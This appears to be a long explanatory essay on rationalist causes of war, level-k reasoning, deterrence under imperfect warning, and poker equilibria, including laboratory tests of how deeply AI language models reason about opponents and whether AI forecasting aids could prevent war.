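Fey and Ramsay show that their result survives some mistakes, such as ignoring bad news or overlooking what a lack of news implies. But they assume equilibrium play, and the result can fail among level-k players. If a level-0 player plays with any number, a level-1 player plays with a 4 or more. A level-2 player plays only with a 6, because a 5 would win, tie and lose equally often and playing costs money. A level-3 player never plays. Two level-1 players will play one time in four. A level-1 and a level-2 player will play one time in 12, and in those games the level-2 player wins two thirds of the time and never loses. A single level-3 player prevents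 play, because either person can refuse.

A state cannot always refuse a war. In *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Cause of War*, Slantchev and Tarar (2011) object to Fey and Ramsay's assumptions that either side can avoid war by choosing to negotiate and that the settlement terms do not depend on how the two sides behave. If either assumption is relaxed, sufficient optimism leads to war in some equilibria. In *On the Proper Use of Game-Theoretic Models in Conflict Studies*, Slantchev (2017) traces the problem to an analogy with trade. Unlike a trader who rejects an offer, a state that walks away from negotiations may be attacked. Any peace that one side finds worse than war gives that side a reason to fight. Slantchev accepts that his objection concerns which model fits a crisis and does not expose a mathematical error.

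Fey and Ramsay chose their assumptions to separate mutual optimism from other causes of war. In the earlier example, A demands $90 and a resolute B refuses. The refusal reveals that B is resolute, and A would now rather take $70 than fight. Only B is now willing to fight, so Fey and Ramsay would attribute the war to the rule that prevents A from revising its demand, not to mutual optimism. They suggest that two states with a hotline could avoid such a war.

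Much of the dispute is therefore about what counts as mutual optimism. Fey and Ramsay agree that private information can lead to war when one side can start it alone. For governments in a crisis, it matters more whether they can still change course after learning from a refusal. In the island blockade, the neighbour's refusal to give way may be a ship already at sea, which leaves only hours to negotiate.

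### Mistrust, misperception and misunderstanding

The models so far assume that each side observes the other's moves correctly. *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2024) allows for errors. It uses *mistrust* for uncertainty about a rival's preferences or capabilities, *misperception* for imperfect observation of its actions, and *misunderstanding* for uncertainty about what the rival has perceived or how much it trusts one's own side, which is a matter of higher-order beliefs.

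Their starting point is the *security dilemma*, in which fear can push two states into a conflict that neither wants. Each state acts peacefully or with hostility. A normal state gets 1 if both are peaceful, 0 if both are hostile, *g* if it is hostile to a peaceful rival, and −*l* if it is peaceful towards a hostile one. Because *g* is less than 1, a normal state prefers peace with a peaceful rival. A bad state is always hostile. If μ is the chance that the rival is bad, and normal rivals are peaceful, then peaceful behaviour is worth (1 − μ) − μ*l* and hostility is worth (1 − μ)*g*. Peace is possible only if

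μ ≤ (1 − *g*) / (1 − *g* + *l*)

With *g* = 0.5 and *l* = 1, the limit is one third, and each side's fear of the other must be below it. If A fears B too much, A will be hostile, and B will be hostile too because it knows this, even if it is sure that A is normal.

Peace can be more likely when one state moves first and the other responds after seeing that move, because a peaceful opening usually gets a peaceful reply. Suppose the second state mistakes a peaceful move for a hostile one 5 percent of the time and replies in kind to what it thinks it saw. With the same payoffs, a normal first mover will open peacefully as long as it thinks the chance that its rival is bad is at most 47 percent.

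When the states repeat this game and take turns to move first, one mistake can trap them in permanent conflict. Consider an example calculated from Acemoglu and Wolitzky's formulas, in which both states are normal but each starts with a 10 percent suspicion that the other is bad. A opens peacefully, but B misreads the move as hostile. B's suspicion jumps to 69 percent, so B responds with hostility and stays hostile when its turn comes to move first. A allows for the possibility that B misread its move, or that it is misreading B's, but its suspicion still rises to 53 percent. This is above the 47 percent limit, so A turns hostile too. Each now expects hostility from a normal rival as well as a bad one, so neither learns anything from further hostility, and the conflict never ends.

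If A could see B's mistake, it would understand why B responded with hostility and would keep making peaceful moves until B read one correctly. In that version of the model, normal states eventually reach lasting peace. A decision aid that shows its users how their own actions look to the rival could therefore be more valuable than one that only classifies the rival's actions. However, the model assumes that states care only about the current round. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that a leader who looks further ahead, or who can make an unusually clear gesture, might end the conflict.

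More accurate observation reduces conflict by less than it reduces errors. In another version of the model, each state remembers only what it saw its rival do the last time the rival moved first. Conflicts now end, because a state knows that over a long period there are many chances for one to start by accident, so an ongoing conflict is weak evidence about the rival. With the numbers above, normal states try peace again every three rounds. If the error rate falls from 5 percent to 1 percent, an apparently hostile act looks more deliberate, and they try again only every 12 rounds. The share of rounds in which at least one of them is hostile therefore falls only from about 10 percent to 6 percent. Reducing errors further hardly lowers this share unless the initial mistrust falls too.

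### Deterrence with imperfect warning

In the security dilemma, normal states prefer peace if their rival is peaceful. In the *deterrence game*, one side prefers to attack if it can escape punishment, and the defender wants to retaliate against an attack but not against peaceful behaviour. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that, when warnings are slightly unreliable, the equilibrium includes occasional attacks. The attacker can't always be peaceful in equilibrium, because the defender would then dismiss every alarm as false and an attack would go unpunished. Nor can it always attack, because the defender would then always retaliate.

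In a numerical example, each side gets 1 from peace and 0 from an attack followed by retaliation. An unanswered attack gives the attacker 2 and the defender −1. Retaliation against a peaceful rival gives the rival −1 and the defender 0.5. An alarm always sounds during an attack and 5 percent of the time when there is no attack. The defender is willing to retaliate if at least a third of alarms are real. In equilibrium, the attacker attacks about 2.4 percent of the time and the defender retaliates after about 53 percent of alarms. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1 percent reduces the attack rate to about 0.5 percent.

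Other improvements in warning can make attacks more common. Suppose the false alarm rate stays at 5 percent, but a new decision aid divides alarms into two kinds. It labels 40 percent of attacks "certain" and never uses that label in peacetime. It labels all other alarms, real and false, "possible." The defender has lost no information, since it could ignore the labels. But at the old attack rate, only 23 percent of "possible" alarms would be real, so the defender would stop retaliating after them. The attacker would then escape punishment for 60 percent of its attacks and would attack more often. In the new equilibrium, it attacks 4 percent of the time, which is just often enough to make the defender willing to retaliate after some "possible" alarms.

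Acemoglu and Wolitzky model cyberattacks in which the defender can't be sure which of several states is responsible. When one state becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects the others less after each attack, so they become bolder too. In this model, missing an attack can be better than blaming the wrong state. A wrong attribution also makes the defender doubt later evidence against the state it blamed.

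Governments sometimes try to deter small encroachments with a *tripwire*, a commitment to respond to anything beyond a certain line. In long-running relationships, this can work if both sides see the evidence that the line has been crossed. If only the defender sees it, the defender is tempted not to respond, because it thinks a false alarm is more likely than a real crossing. The rival can anticipate this, so deterrence fails. Secret assessments from a decision aid would therefore be a poor basis for a tripwire.

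### A bluffing example with unequal depth

None of these models combines crisis bargaining with players who reason to different depths. *A Game-Free Microfoundation of Mutual Optimism* (2019) comes closest, because it studies players who draw too few inferences about each other. In its simplest version, two players each have either resources *R* or nothing, and the winner of a war takes everything minus the cost of fighting. Suppose that *R* is 100, the cost is 40, and a rich player beats a poor one 80 percent of the time. A poor player who reasons correctly expects to lose 4 by going to war. A naive one multiplies its average chance of winning, 35 percent, by its average gain from victory, 10, and expects to gain 3.5. It overlooks that rich rivals, the only ones worth defeating, are harder to defeat. The model compares naive with sophisticated expectations but does not cover how a deeper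 reasoner would exploit a shallower one.

The following constructed example does have unequal depth. A challenger wants something that a defender holds. The defender is strong with probability 1/4 and weak otherwise, and only the defender knows which. A strong defender always threatens to fight. A weak one either concedes or bluffs by making the same threat. It gets −1 for conceding, 0 if it bluffs and the challenger backs down, and −2 if it bluffs and the challenger attacks. After a threat, the challenger gets 0 for backing down, 1 for attacking a weak defender and −2 for attacking a strong one.

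In equilibrium, neither side can be predictable, much as in poker:

- *The weak defender bluffs two thirds of the time.* Threats then come from strong defenders with probability (1/4) / (1/4 + 3/4 × 2/3) = 1/3. Attacking is worth 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 2 = 0, the same as backing down.
- *The challenger attacks after half of all threats.* A bluff then costs the weak defender 1/2 × 2 = 1 on average, the same as conceding.

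War with a strong defender occurs with probability 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8.

Now replace equilibrium with level-k reasoning, starting from a level-0 defender who is truthful. A level-1 challenger believes every threat and always backs down. A level-2 defender therefore always bluffs when weak. A level-3 challenger expects three quarters of threats to be bluffs. Attacking is worth 3/4 × 1 − 1/4 × 2 = 1/4, so it always attacks. A level-4 defender expects this and stops bluffing. The cycle then begins again, with a level-5 challenger who backs down. Different pairings lead to very different outcomes:

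| Defender | Challenger | Chance of war with a strong defender | Chance of an attack on a bluffing defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 (truthful) | Level 1 (backs down) | 0 | 0 |
| Level 2 (always bluffs) | Level 1 (backs down) | 0 | 0 |
| Level 2 (always bluffs) | Level 3 (attacks) | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Level 4 (truthful) | Level 3 (attacks) | 1/4 | 0 |
| Level 4 (truthful) | Level 1 (backs down) | 0 | 0 |
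| Equilibrium | Equilibrium | 1/8 | 1/4 |

A defender that reasons more deeply than its challenger is safe against a level-1 challenger but not against a level-3 one. A level-4 defender never bluffs, yet the level-3 challenger attacks after every threat and loses 2 each time. Announcing that it no longer bluffs wouldn't help the defender, because a level-2 defender, which does bluff, would say the same. Equal depth does not guarantee safety either. When both sides reason their way to equilibrium, the challenger fights a strong defender one time in eight. A level-2 defender and a level-1 challenger never fight, but the challenger loses out by giving way to every bluff.

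The example does not support a general rule about who should have the better aid, and its numbers depend on the assumption that the level-0 defender is truthful. If the level-0 defender always bluffed, the level-1 challenger would attack and the level-2 defender would be honest, so the same depths of reasoning would produce different outcomes.

### Would better forecasting prevent war?

If private information causes wars, AI decision aids that predict a rival's strength and resolve might prevent them. The bluffing example supports this claim, but only under certain conditions. Suppose that the challenger acquires an aid that identifies the defender's type correctly 80 percent of the time. The result depends on whether the defender knows about it:

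| Challenger's aid | Weak defenders who bluff | Chance of war with a strong defender | Chance of an attack on a bluffing defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2/3 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 80 percent accurate, and the defender knows | 1/6 | 1/32 | 1/16 |
| 80 percent accurate, but the defender does not know | 2/3 | 1/20 | 2/5 |

When the defender knows about the challenger's aid, it bluffs much less often, and the total chance of an attack falls from 37.5 percent to about 9 percent. When the aid is secret, the defender keeps bluffing and the challenger calls most of its bluffs. War with a strong defender becomes rarer, but the total chance of an attack rises to 45 percent. A challenger that valued a concession as much as a successful attack would prefer the defender to know about the aid. But a challenger without an aid would also want the defender to think it had one, so the defender may not believe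 a challenger that claims to have an aid.

It also matters whether an aid predicts a rival's costs of war or its military strength. *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (Fey and Ramsay, 2011) compares uncertainty about each. If both sides know that their chances of winning are even, an equal split of the $100 is better than war for both, whatever their costs. When strength is uncertain, no single split is better than war for both sides in every case, since a B with an 80 percent chance of winning and a cost of $20 would reject anything below $60. Fey and Ramsay prove that, when the costs of war are low, uncertainty about strength creates some risk of war under every bargaining procedure in which agreements are voluntary, unless an outside party subsidises peace. An aid that reveals military strength would therefore address a problem that is harder to solve by bargaining than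 the one addressed by an aid that reveals only a rival's costs.

There is some evidence that transparency reduces the risk of serious conflict. The forum essay *AI Prediction Services and Risks of War* cites a study by Bryan Early and Erik Gartzke, who found that states with reconnaissance satellites were significantly less likely to be involved in military disputes with high casualties. This is only a correlation, and states that can afford satellites differ from others in many ways. The essay also gives reasons to doubt that better prediction would have the same effect. States that want better terms have a reason to make themselves harder to predict, and the essay cites a model by Adam Meirowitz and Anne Sartori in which states that begin with no military secrets choose to create some. According to the essay, prediction is likely to reduce the risk of war between a great power and a small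 one, but to change little between two great powers.

A forecast can also add to a government's private information. If two governments rely on separate aids with different data, each may place more confidence in its own estimate and less in its rival's. In the $100 example, the bargaining range disappears if each aid gives its own side a 75 percent chance of victory. Publishing the forecasts might reveal the error, but it could also expose sources, and each government would have a motive to exaggerate.

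Some of the relevant information may not exist before a crisis. *War Is in the Error Term* (Gartzke 1999) argues that the onset of war is partly random, so explaining why a particular war began is like explaining why a coin landed on heads. If so, an AI decision aid might estimate the risk of war well and still be unable to predict which crises will end in war.

Even with perfect information, states may be unable to commit themselves to a deal, which is the other major cause of war that Fearon identifies. A declining state may fear that a rising rival will demand more once it is stronger, and no court can enforce the rival's promise not to. An AI aid that made the declining state more certain of its rival's rise could strengthen the case for attacking early.

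## Laboratory tests of how deeply AI models reason about opponents

Experiments can test whether an AI decision aid would let a state reason further than its rival. Researchers began by giving language models games that economists had used to test people. *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Kader and Lee, 2024) used three of these games, including the guessing games of Costa-Gomes and Crawford. Zhang and Sarkar report that models built to reason at length before answering reached about three steps of reasoning in the guessing games, while people reached fewer than two.

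Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory*, estimated the average number of steps of reasoning about an opponent for 22 models in 13 games. The results varied widely from game to game. OpenAI's o1 averaged 4.7 steps in a purely competitive game but 0.1 in a game that mixed conflict and cooperation, while DeepSeek-R1 averaged 0.1 in the first and 2.7 in the second. In the competitive game, telling models to think step by step raised Claude 3 Opus's average from 1.1 to 4.3 but lowered GPT-4o's from 1.5 to 0.5.

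Some of this variation may come from the games. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player does better by defecting whatever the other player does, so players at every level from 1 upward defect. A model that cooperates for reasons unrelated to its depth of reasoning will still look like a shallow reasoner. In another of the 13 games, six models had exactly the same estimate, 4.225, which suggests that the game could not distinguish between them.

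### Games that reveal depth

Zhang and Sarkar illustrate the problem with a negotiation game that an earlier study used to measure depth of reasoning. In a simple version, two players each claim part of a pool of ten coins. If the claims total ten or less, each player gets what they claimed. Otherwise, both get nothing. Suppose a level-0 player claims seven coins. A level-1 player expects this and claims the remaining three. A level-2 player expects a claim of three and claims seven, as the level-0 player did. An observer who sees a claim of seven cannot tell whether the player reasoned two steps or none.

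An action therefore reveals depth only if each depth leads to a different action. If *a*ₖ is the choice of a level-*k* player, a game can measure depth up to *K* only if

*a*ⱼ ≠ *a*ₖ whenever 0 ≤ *j* < *k* ≤ *K*

No game with a limited number of choices can meet this condition at every depth, because the sequence must eventually repeat itself.

Familiar games have another weakness. Their solutions appear many times in the text from which language models learn, so a model may recall the answer without working it out. Zhang and Sarkar changed the numbers in three known games and invented a fourth, in which five players sit in a ring:

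| Game | Choices | Payoff | Choices at levels 0, 1, 2 and so on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified 11–20 | 50 to 70 | Own number, plus 24 if it is exactly 2 below the opponent's, or 8 if it is exactly 1 below | 70, 68, 66, … 50 |
| All-pay auction | 0 to 10 | 12 for the higher bid or 6 each for a tie, minus own bid, win or lose | 0, 1, 2, … 10 |
| Nash demand | 1 to 20 | Own demand if the two total 20 or less; otherwise 80 percent of it for the lower demand and nothing for the other | 20, 19, 18, … 11, 9 |
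| Ring 11–20 | 1 to 20 | Own number, plus 10 if it is exactly 3 below the left neighbour's, plus 3 if it is exactly 7 above the right neighbour's | 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16, 13 |

In the first three games, a model could work out one step and then continue the pattern. In the ring game, this shortcut eventually leads to a worse choice. A player who expects 11 from both neighbours would get 8 + 10 = 18 by going three lower again, to 8, but 18 + 3 = 21 by choosing 18.

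### Opponents described in words

In August 2026, Zhang and Sarkar tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Qwen 3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B against opponents at levels 0 to 9. In one condition, the model read a description of how the opponent reasons. In the other, it could look up only 30 of the opponent's past moves. The table gives the percentage of correct choices, first with the description and then with the past moves:

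| Model | Modified 11–20 | All-pay auction | Nash demand | Ring 11–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49 / 81 | 54 / 14 | 49 / 2 | 41 / 61 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 91 / 90.5 | 92.5 / 10 | 83.5 / 1 | 86 / 64 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 88.5 / 90 | 87.5 / 14 | 88 / 2.5 | 71 / 66 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 89.5 / 80.5 | 91 / 18 | 86.5 / 0.5 | 87 / 55 |

With a description, three of the four models were right most of the time in every game. Their results in the ring game suggest that they worked through the steps rather than just continuing a pattern. Gemma began to fail at depths 9 and 10, far deeper than people usually reason.

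Claude Sonnet 4.6 did much worse, but its mistakes were consistent. When the correct answer took more than four steps to reach, it usually stopped one step short, as if it had mistaken a level-5 opponent for a level-4 one. The steps it did write out were correct. If answers one level off are counted as correct, its accuracy rises to between 91 and 100 percent.

The wording of the opponent descriptions may have caused this mistake. Zhang and Sarkar described opponents at levels 0 to 3 in ordinary sentences, such as "a basic strategic thinker", but from level 4 they named the level and explained the numbering. Claude's errors also began at level 4, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of wording from that of depth. Either cause would matter for a decision aid, because an error of one level can turn an attack into a retreat, as in the previous section's bluffing example.

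### Opponents known only from their moves

When the models were given only past moves, accuracy stayed at 80 to 91 percent in the modified 11–20 game but fell to between 10 and 18 percent in the auction and below 3 percent in the Nash demand game. Zhang and Sarkar's scoring method probably exaggerates this drop.

The past moves included random errors, even in the least noisy version, which the table reports. Zhang and Sarkar counted a choice as correct only if it was the best reply to the move the opponent would make without errors. The best reply to the opponent's actual mixture of moves can be different, and their payoffs and sampling formula make it possible to calculate how different:

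- *In the auction, a level-3 opponent bids 3 about 63 percent of the time and usually bids more otherwise.* The "correct" bid of 4 would earn 5.0 on average, but a bid of 5 would earn 5.9.
- *In the Nash demand game, a level-3 opponent demands 17 about 44 percent of the time and usually demands less otherwise.* The "correct" demand of 16 would earn 5.7, but a demand of 13 would earn 9.4.
- *In the modified 11–20 game, a level-3 opponent requests 64 about 95 percent of the time.* The "correct" request of 62 is also the most profitable.

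A model that maximized its earnings against these opponents would miss the "correct" answer by one level in the auction and by three in the Nash demand game. The results fit this explanation. If answers one level off count as correct, accuracy rises to between 77 and 90 percent in the auction but stays at 6 percent or less in the Nash demand game.

The same problem affects the results for the shallowest and deepest opponents. Zhang and Sarkar report that the models reasoned several steps too far against level-0 opponents, whose past moves were completely random. In the auction, the most profitable bid against random bids is 10, which is also what a level-10 player would bid, but the "correct" answer was 1. Against level-9 opponents in the modified 11–20 game, the models requested 70 instead of the "correct" 50 in 64 of 80 trials. A request of 50 would have earned about 68 on average, while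 a request of 70 guaranteed 70.

The low scores are therefore weak evidence that the models failed to identify their opponents. They do show that the best reply to a rival that makes mistakes depends not only on how deeply it reasons, but also on how often it errs and in which direction.

### Is it harder to calculate or to identify the opponent?

Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, tested the two skills separately in a hide-and-seek game. In each round, both players choose one of two places. The seeker wins a point if the choices match, and the hider wins one if they differ. The opponents were programs that learn from each round and reason up to two steps about the other player, much like those of De Weerd and colleagues. The experimenters could read the programs' beliefs directly and check the model's estimates against them.

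Given the exact rules by which an opponent revised its beliefs, GPT-5.4 worked out the opponent's probabilities almost perfectly at 52 of 54 points. Without the rules, it had to infer from past moves what the opponent expected it to do, and its average squared error was more than twice what it would have been if it had always guessed 50 percent. When Xie and colleagues told it what the opponent really believed, it chose the best action in 52 of 54 decisions, compared with 36 when it relied on its own estimate.

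This test is small, and it supplied unusually helpful information. A hider who expects the seeker to look on the left will probably go right, so knowing the hider's belief almost reveals its next move. Still, the experiment scored each choice against the opponent's actual probabilities, so it avoids the scoring problem in Zhang and Sarkar's test.

Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026), in *GENSTRAT*, found a similar gap in card games with betting. They had models play against fixed computer programs, with and without a description of the program's strategy. On a scale from 0 for the worst possible reply to 1 for the best, GPT-5.4 scored 0.81 without the description and about 1 with it, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 0.71 to about 1. Llama 3.3 70B, an older and weaker model, scored 0.53 either way. The models played single deals and remembered nothing between them, so they had little chance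 to work out the program's strategy for themselves. The results show how much knowing an opponent's strategy helps a model that can use that knowledge.

The stronger models of 2026 therefore seem to be worse at identifying an opponent than at using what they are told about it, while some weaker models struggle with both. A state with a capable decision aid may gain more from better intelligence about its rival than from a model that reasons more deeply.

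The models can also be easy to predict. In 50-round matches, Xie and colleagues' second-order program beat the largest version of Qwen2.5, an older open model, by an average of 13 points when the model was the seeker and 16 when it was the hider. The model would have broken even by choosing at random. A version less than a twentieth of the size lost by only 5 and 11 points, respectively, so greater size did not protect the model against a simple program that learned its patterns of play.

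### Memorised games and new ones

A model that has memorised the solutions to well-known games may fail when the situation is new. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (Nie, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a small model, Qwen3.5-9B. The model gave perfect answers for textbook games but did poorly when asked to find an equilibrium in unnamed tables of random payoffs. Its answers were scored by *exploitability*, which is how much a strategy loses, relative to equilibrium play, against an opponent who plays the best counter to it. Counting only the best of four attempts, the model came close to equilibrium in 34 percent of games with two choices per player, 18 percent with three and 2 percent with five, and showing it solved examples made its performance worse.

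Changing a familiar game can also reveal memorised habits. *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2026) tested older models, up to Claude Sonnet 4. Renaming the moves caused the stronger models little trouble, but changing the payoffs caused more. In one version of rock–paper–scissors, a win or loss between rock and paper counted triple. In equilibrium, players of this version choose scissors three times in five, and rock and paper once in five each. Many models still chose all three about equally often. An opponent who noticed could play paper every time and gain an average of two thirds of a point per round.

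These tests used small or older models, but Shadarevian and colleagues included several models from September 2026 in a tournament of 12 models over more than 40,000 matches. A program generated 50 new card games that combined betting rounds, auctions, hidden cards and chances to peek at the opponent's hand in unfamiliar ways. GPT-6 Astra had the highest average winnings, though its lead over GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro was within the margin of error. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 tied just behind these four.

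Shadarevian and colleagues could calculate the equilibrium for 27 of the games. Against a perfect equilibrium player, the five strongest models they tested broke even, and 99.1 percent of GPT-6 Astra's decisions were as good as any available. The best current models can handle games they have never seen. The ranking also held in new kinds of game, including a market and a negotiation.

A model can break even against an equilibrium player and still be easy to exploit. In ordinary rock–paper–scissors, a player who always chooses rock breaks even against someone who randomises correctly, but loses every round to someone who has noticed the habit. The strongest models in the tournament almost always gave the same answer in the same position, though this seemed to hurt them little in these games. An opponent that changed its play to exploit one of their decisions at a time would have gained only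 about 0.06 chips per deal against the top models, but one that exploited all their habits together might have gained more.

Models did not win more when their written reasoning focused more on the opponent, even in games where the choice of opponent mattered most. Planning ahead and reasoning about hidden cards were associated with higher winnings in games that required them. But in Zhang and Sarkar's experiment, all four models were more accurate in trials where they wrote that the opponent was thinking about their choice. The results may differ because Zhang and Sarkar's models could look up past moves, while a single deal of cards gives a player little evidence about its opponent.

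### Training models to reason about opponents

Training can improve both calculation and prediction. Nie and colleagues trained their small model on solved games with two or three choices per player. In games with five choices, training raised its rate of success within four attempts from 2 to 61 percent, although only a third of the trained model's first answers succeeded.

In *Strat-Reasoner*, He, Lai and colleagues (2026) trained another small model, Qwen3-4B, to reason about its opponent. At each turn, the model writes down what the opponent was trying to do, what the opponent expects it to do, what it plans to do, and how the opponent will respond. During training, another copy of the model compares these statements with the opponent's own written reasoning and next move. The model is rewarded for accurate predictions as well as for winning.

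In Kuhn poker, a three-card version of poker, the model's score against an equilibrium player rose from 71 to 94 out of 100 when it moved first. In Leduc hold'em, a larger poker game that it had not been trained on, its score rose from 61 to 70, compared with 81 for GPT-5-mini. In a cooperative card game, the training did not improve on existing methods when He and colleagues removed the reward for predicting the other player's reasoning.

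This method requires access to the opponent's private reasoning, which a rival government will not provide. A state could train its aid against its own officials or other AI models, but the aid might then learn to predict people and systems unlike its real opponent. The method would be more useful if the rival's own aid ran on a model that anyone could download and question. Xie and colleagues found that a model trained this way can depend heavily on being told what kind of opponent it faces. Their model's prediction error more than quadrupled without that information. Including examples without it in training reduced the error by about a third.

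### What abstract games leave out

In these tests, the model is given the rules and the value of every outcome to both sides. In a crisis, a government is often most unsure of its rival's payoffs. Zhang and Sarkar also told the models how a level-0 player behaves, a starting point that a government must guess. If the guess is wrong, an aid could calculate every step correctly and still advise an attack when it should advise restraint, as the earlier bluffing example implies.

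Unlike a crisis, most of these games are also pure contests, and a model that is good at beating opponents may be bad at reaching a settlement. Georgousis and colleagues had models play 16 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against copies of themselves. Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet cooperated throughout and earned the full 64 points. Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1 defected much more often and averaged between 31 and 49 points. Georgousis and colleagues suggest that more reasoning may have made cooperation harder to reach, although the models also differed in other ways.

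Each opponent in Zhang and Sarkar's games also reasoned at a fixed depth, and none tried to hide it. A rival that knew an aid was analyzing its moves could behave simply in minor disputes and save its deeper reasoning for a serious one. The games allow no threats, promises or private messages either, so they cannot show whether a model would detect a bluff or bluff convincingly.

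## Poker and other two-player contests

Two-player poker resembles a crisis in that each player has private information, can bluff, and must guess how the other will interpret each move. But poker is *zero-sum*, meaning that one player wins exactly what the other loses. This gives players a protection against opponents who reason more deeply, and governments in a crisis lack that protection.

In an equilibrium, the opponent cannot gain by changing strategy. If the opponent's gains are one's own losses, no such change can make one worse off. An equilibrium strategy therefore secures what Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, call the game value, the average result when both sides play perfectly. The game value may favour one seat at the table, but if the players take turns in each seat, an equilibrium player cannot lose on average, even to an opponent who reasons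 ten steps further or owns a copy of the player's software.

### How much to bluff

Suppose Alice and Bob are playing for a pot of $100. Alice's hand is equally likely to be a certain winner or a certain loser, and only she knows which. She can *check*, which means they compare hands without further betting, or bet $100. If she bets, Bob can *call* by adding $100, or *fold* and give her the pot.

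If Alice bets only her winning hands, Bob should always fold, and she wins $100 half the time, or $50 on average. If she bets every hand, Bob should always call. She then wins $200 half the time and loses $100 half the time, which is again $50 on average. She does better in equilibrium:

- *Alice bets all her winning hands and half her losing ones.* One bet in three is then a bluff. Calling wins Bob $200 one time in three and costs him $100 two times in three, which averages zero, the same as folding.
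- *Bob calls half of her bets.* A bluff then wins Alice $100 half the time and costs her $100 half the time, which averages zero, the same as checking a losing hand.

Alice now averages $75 whatever Bob believes about her reasoning, because her average is the same whether he calls or folds. If he calls every bet, she wins $200 with half her hands and loses $100 with a quarter of them. If he always folds, she wins $100 with three quarters of her hands.

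For a pot of *P* and a bet of *B*, the share of bets that are bluffs is *B* / (*P* + 2*B*), and the share of bets that the other player calls is *P* / (*P* + *B*). If Alice could bet only $50 into a $100 pot, a quarter of her bets would be bluffs and Bob would call two thirds of them. The share of bluffs rises with the size of the bet because the caller risks more.

### Counterfactual regret minimisation

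Real poker is too large for this kind of algebra. Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, in which players may bet any amount they have, has more than 10¹⁶⁴ positions, according to Li, Wang and Huang (2026), in *PokerSkill*. The standard way to approximate an equilibrium is *counterfactual regret minimisation*, in which a program plays against itself and gradually shifts towards the actions it should have taken:

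1. At every decision point, the program starts by choosing each available action equally often.
2. It works out how much each action would earn on average, given the current strategies of both players. The calculation is counterfactual because it assumes that the player meant to reach this point. It weights the result only by how likely the cards and the opponent's choices are to lead there.
3. The *regret* for an action is what it would have earned minus what the current mixture of actions earned. The program adds this to a running total.
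4. In the next round, the program chooses actions in proportion to their total regrets, ignoring negative ones. If no total is positive, it chooses equally again.
5. After many rounds, it averages the strategies from all of them. This average approaches an equilibrium.

The first seven rounds for Alice and Bob's game look like this:

| Round | Winning hands Alice bets | Losing hands Alice bets | Bets Bob calls |
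|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | all | 1/2 | all |
| 3 | all | none | all |
| 4 | all | none | 1/4 |
| 5 | all | none | none |
| 6 | all | none | none |
| 7 | all | 2/3 | none |
| Equilibrium | all | 1/2 | 1/2 |

In the first round, half of Alice's bets are bluffs, so Bob regrets not calling more. When he calls everything, she regrets bluffing and stops. He then regrets calling and stops, so she starts bluffing again. Level-k players go through a similar cycle, with each level beating the one below. The program avoids this cycle by averaging over all of it, so it doesn't need to estimate how deeply the opponent reasons.

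Bluffing needs no insight into the opponent's psychology. Začiragić, Plaat and Batenburg (2025), in *Analysis of Bluffing by DQN and CFR in Leduc Hold'em Poker*, trained two programs against each other in a simplified form of poker. One (CFR) minimised regret, and the other (DQN) learned by trial and error which actions worked best. Both bluffed without being instructed to. CFR bluffed more often, but the opponent folded to a similar share of each program's bluffs. The training was too short to reach equilibrium, so these bluffing rates don't show how often a perfect player would bluff.

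Regret minimisation led to the first programs that beat top professionals at no-limit Texas hold'em. Libratus, by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, won a two-player match in 2017 after using more than 15 million core-hours (a core-hour is one processor core running for an hour). In 2019 their program Pluribus beat professionals at six-player tables. Neither program won by building detailed models of individual opponents. Libratus analysed its opponents' bets between sessions, but only to find the parts of its own strategy that most needed work. Pluribus had no guarantee against losing, because with more than two players an equilibrium strategy can lose when several others change theirs, for instance by forming an alliance.

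### Exploiting an opponent safely

An equilibrium player gives up some profit for this safety. Suppose Bob calls only 30 percent of Alice's bets. Her equilibrium strategy still earns $75, but she could earn more by bluffing more:

| Losing hands Alice bets | Her average if Bob calls 30 percent | Her average if Bob finds the best counter |
|---|---|---|
| None | $65 | $50 |
| Half (equilibrium) | $75 | $75 |
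| 60 percent | $77 | $70 |
| All | $85 | $50 |

Bluffing with every losing hand gains Alice $10 if she is right about Bob. But if he has been folding to set a trap and now calls everything, it costs her $25. If these are the only two possibilities, she should bluff this often only if she is more than 71 percent sure that Bob is not setting a trap.

She will need many hands before she can be confident about how Bob plays. If he has called 6 of her last 20 bets, he may be calling too rarely, but an equilibrium player would also call 6 or fewer about 6 percent of the time. Over only 5 bets, an equilibrium player would call one or none about 19 percent of the time.

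In 2015, Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm worked out when a player can exploit an opponent and still expect to win at least as much as equilibrium play guarantees. Their player keeps a safety allowance, which grows when the opponent makes a mistake that loses money even against equilibrium play. For example, suppose Alice checks a winning hand and gets $100, when betting it would have averaged $150 against Bob's equilibrium strategy. Bob can then risk up to $50 of expected loss on exploiting her in later hands. Even if he has misjudged her, his expected winnings over the whole match are no lower than in equilibrium.

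Only some mistakes add to the allowance. When Bob calls too rarely, Alice's equilibrium strategy earns no more than before, so she has nothing extra to risk. In rock–paper–scissors, every move breaks even against an equilibrium player, so the allowance never grows and any attempt to exploit the opponent gives up some safety.

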